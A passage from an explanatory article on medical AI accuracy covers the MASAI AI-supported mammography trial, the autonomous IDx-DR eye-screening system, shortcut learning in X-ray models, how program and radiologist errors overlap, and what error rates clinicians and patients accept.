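|---|---:|---:|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
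| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened, with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. But some tumours would never have harmed the woman, so finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's final screening. These cancers tend to be more dangerous than those that screening finds.

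The group with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, against 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading therefore met the 20 per cent margin for non-inferiority, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they set the margin by weighing interval cancers against the radiologists' workload. At the control group's rate, a 20 per cent increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

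The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. The women were randomly assigned, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but doctors found 420 in the group with AI and 355 in the other. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Most of the remaining 65 would either have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. Earlier detection may save some women's lives, but women with harmless cancers would be hurt by treatment they didn't need.

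The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on whether the extra detection is useful. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. They found ten more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, but 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which usually grow slowly. If the extra detection is useful, the group screened with AI should have fewer advanced cancers in later rounds.

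MASAI tested radiologists using AI, not AI alone. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman, and they often overruled the program. Among the first 80,000 women, the program put 490 in its highest-risk category. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 had cancer. If the program had recalled the other 301 as well, false alarms in the group screened with AI could have risen by nearly half.

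The trial also used one program and one make of mammography machine, and all the reading took place at one Swedish centre with mostly experienced radiologists. The results may not apply to clinics with other equipment or less experienced staff.

### A system that works without a doctor

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, found that AI alone did about as well as two radiologists at reading mammograms. Its senior author, Fredrik Strand, told AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". However, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in that study still read every mammogram, and the program served as an extra reader that never cleared a woman on its own. Lång and colleagues prefer to leave the final decision with a radiologist, partly because the legal position of a program that reads alone is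 uncertain.

Since 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has allowed a program called IDx-DR to work alone on another disease, diabetic retinopathy, which damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the program analyses the photographs without a specialist checking them. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), it returns one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in 12 months.

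The FDA judged IDx-DR largely on a trial with preset targets of 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. The researchers compared the program's answers with those of an expert reading centre, which had wider photographs and a cross-sectional scan of each eye. IDx-DR flagged 173 of 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and specificity 90.7 per cent.

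The estimated sensitivity was above the target of 85 per cent, but its confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be slightly below the target. IDx-DR would have failed if 85 per cent had been a limit of the kind MASAI used, but the trial's formal statistical test used a lower limit.

The trial did not measure how well doctors would have done with the same patients. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye doctors found only 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases by a similar standard, but those doctors saw different patients. The comparison may also matter less because fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. For many of them the alternative to the program is no examination, which makes a fixed target reasonable.

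IDx-DR looks only for diabetic eye disease, so it can miss other conditions that a specialist might notice. In the trial, it cleared 6 of 11 people with a sign of possible glaucoma and 13 of 26 with deposits or tissue loss that can indicate another eye disease. A patient who is told to return for screening in 12 months may believe that their eyes are healthy.

FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* set up a category for later programs of this kind. The category's rules require companies to describe their performance testing, including the patients and the clinical setting, but do not set a minimum accuracy or require a program to beat a doctor. Medicine as a whole has no agreed threshold either. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026) notes that developers largely set their own performance targets, often with no clear sign that they considered what doctors and patients want.

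### Shortcuts in medical images

A program that meets its accuracy target can still fail in another hospital if it has learned a shortcut. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from two American institutions. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from one showed pneumonia, compared with 1 per cent from the other. The networks could tell the institutions apart almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that radiographers use to show left and right.

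Recognising which institution an X-ray came from was nearly enough to do well on the test. A program could ignore the lungs and simply give a higher score to every X-ray from the institution with more pneumonia. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, it would rank them correctly about 86 per cent of the time, counting ties as half correct. The trained network scored 93 per cent by this measure on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 82 per cent on X-rays from a third.

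Programs for detecting COVID-19 failed in the same way. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined programs trained on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another. The programs relied on differences between the collections, such as text on the image and the position of the patient's shoulders, and did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

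These were research programs, so their faults are not evidence that the systems now in clinics rely on the same cues. But a system in clinical use can also do worse than its laboratory results suggest. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory collection, ten points higher than in the clinics. That drop may have causes other than shortcuts, since clinic staff took poorer photographs and the reading centre had more information to catch the program's mistakes.

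### Do programs and radiologists miss the same cancers?

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, a South Korean study, provides a real version of the invented table of 1,000 cases. All the women had had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. Researchers compared the radiologists' original readings of the mammograms with those of a program working alone.

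| | Program found | Program missed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Radiologists found | 205 | 38 | 243 |
| Radiologists missed | 66 | 145 | 211 |
| Total | 271 | 183 | 454 |

The program would have found 66 cancers that the radiologists missed and missed 38 that they found. Error consistency, or κ, is about 0.54, so the program and the radiologists failed together much more often than chance would predict. Part of that agreement probably has little to do with how they read, because doctors found the missed cancers by other means, such as ultrasound, and some may have been invisible on a mammogram to any reader.

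The cancers that programs miss tend to be small. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that only the program or only human readers had caught. The median size was 9 millimetres for those the program missed and 21 for those people missed. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found a similar pattern among 95 cancers. The eight that the program missed averaged about 10 millimetres, and the 15 that at least one radiologist missed averaged 16. Four of those 15 appeared only as a difference between the breasts or an area of increased density, and the program missed no cancers of this type. Both studies are too small to establish a rule, but they suggest that people sometimes overlook a large, vague change that a program catches.

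Many of the cases the programs miss are also difficult for people. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, a program failed to locate 13 tumours, and the median error rate of human readers on those tumours was 63 per cent. The program also made a less human kind of error in five breasts with cancer, where its overall score was high enough to recall the woman but it failed to locate four of the eight tumours. A count of recalled women would include all five as successes, but a doctor who trusted the program's marks might look in the wrong place.

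Newer software can get better at detecting the cancers radiologists find without getting better at detecting those they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a later one. The share of screen-detected cancers that received the top score rose from 87.1 to 93.5 per cent. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share stayed at about 45 per cent. Many interval cancers were probably not visible at screening, since reviewers find highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

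A program that reads many kinds of X-ray has made stranger mistakes. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* tested the program and 26 radiologists on images like those in a British specialist exam. The program misread 14 of the 148 images that more than 90 per cent of the radiologists read correctly. One showed a pelvis with Paget's disease, a bone disorder. The program called it normal because its developers had not trained it to recognise the disease. It also reported a fracture in a child's healthy shoulder, which all the radiologists had read correctly.

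### When different errors help

Suppose a radiologist and a program each miss 20 of 100 cancers. If they miss the same 20, adding the program finds no more cancers. If their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only about 4. In the South Korean study, the two together would have found 309 of the 454 cancers, or 68 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the radiologists and 60 per cent for the program alone.

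Recalling every woman either reader flags would also send more healthy women for tests, because it would include both readers' false alarms. Screening programmes limit this with consensus meetings, in which two radiologists discuss a doubtful case before recalling anyone.

When the program reads alone, nobody catches the errors that only it makes. The 38 women whose cancers only the radiologists found would receive a clear result. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept a program as an extra reader but reject it as the only reader, even though its error rate is the same in both roles.

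MASAI gives some idea of how a program might perform alone on the easiest cases. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, the program gave low scores, from 1 to 7, to 30,464, about three quarters of the group assigned to it. Radiologists found cancer in six of them. Letting the program clear these women by itself would have saved a great deal of work but missed those six, out of 244 cancers found in the whole group. The true number missed could be higher, because only one radiologist read each of these examinations and could see that the program had rated it low risk.

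Automation bias is the tendency to accept a program's answer too readily. In the MASAI trial, this bias was expected to help, because low scores would discourage needless recalls and high scores would make radiologists look harder. The overall results fit that expectation, but a wrong low score may also make a radiologist less suspicious of a cancer the program has missed.

Invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, deserves watching for this reason. Radiologists with AI found 31 of these cancers, while those without it found 40. Chance could easily explain the difference, and Hernström and colleagues cite a separate study that does not support the idea that programs give these cancers low scores. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may rely on AI more as evidence of its safety accumulates, so a team that works well in a trial could work less well later.

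### What error rates would people accept?

A hospital in Copenhagen introduced a program to diagnose osteoarthritis from knee X-rays, and it misdiagnosed the first patient. The staff were surprised by how sceptical this made them. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report a poll of their radiology department on what error rate would be acceptable in reports on such X-rays. The 44 people in the analysis, who could include secretaries as well as radiologists, would accept errors in 11.3 per cent of reports from people but only 6.8 per cent of those from AI.

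The poll is weak evidence about health workers in general. It covered one department, and everyone answered the question about people first. The researchers excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted an error rate of 30 per cent from people and 80 per cent from AI. Including those answers narrows the gap from 4.5 to 3.3 percentage points, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests the gap would no longer be statistically significant.

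The 6.8 per cent limit for AI was also stricter than what people achieve. In an earlier test, human readers disagreed with experts on 10 to 14 per cent of knee X-rays, and the program did so on 13 per cent. The limit would therefore exclude the program even though it did about as well as the staff, and applying the same limit to the staff would leave the hospital with nobody to read the X-rays. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI need not always make fewer errors than people, as long as it meets a reasonable standard and helps understaffed departments.

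Some specialists would hold AI to a much higher standard. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports that 30.3 per cent of the Australian dermatologists surveyed said AI should match the best dermatologist before anyone uses it to support diagnoses. This resembles the proposal to hold self-driving cars to the standard of the safest few drivers.

How patients judge AI errors against human ones seems to depend on the question they are asked. The Swedish women interviewed for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* forgave a radiologist's missed cancer much more readily than an AI's, because they felt that people naturally make mistakes. Two of them added that an AI's errors could be systematic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm. This is a stronger reason, and it also applies to robotaxi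 fleets. But when patients in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* ranked different ways of deciding on their treatment, the error rate and a second check mattered much more to them than whether a person or an AI decided. They also hardly minded whether a person or an AI did the second check.

### How medicine differs from driving

Patients have more say over medical AI than pedestrians have over robotaxis. The Swedish researchers described the MASAI trial in the women's screening invitations and let them opt out, and 172 of 106,106 declined. The ethics authority did not require written consent.

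Medical AI also puts few bystanders at risk. A false alarm may take up an appointment that another patient needs, but the woman a misread mammogram could harm is the same one who hopes to benefit from the screening. Risk can still shift between groups of patients if a program reads some people's images less accurately than others'. MASAI did not record ethnicity, so it cannot show whether this happened between ethnic groups.

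A second opinion is much more useful in a hospital than on the road. Radiologists can discuss a doubtful mammogram, and further tests can correct a false alarm before anyone begins treatment. When a child runs out from behind a car, there is no time for that. A driverless car can benefit from having systems that make different errors only if those systems check one another within a fraction of a second.

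Doctors also usually learn the correct answer. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious spot is cancer, and interval cancers reveal many of the misses. But experts disagree about arthritic knees, and a cancer that nobody ever finds counts as a correct all-clear. A mammogram stays the same whoever reads it, so Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's images and test updated software on them. Engineers can also replay a car's recordings to new software, but if it brakes earlier than the old version did, they have to guess what the other drivers would have done.
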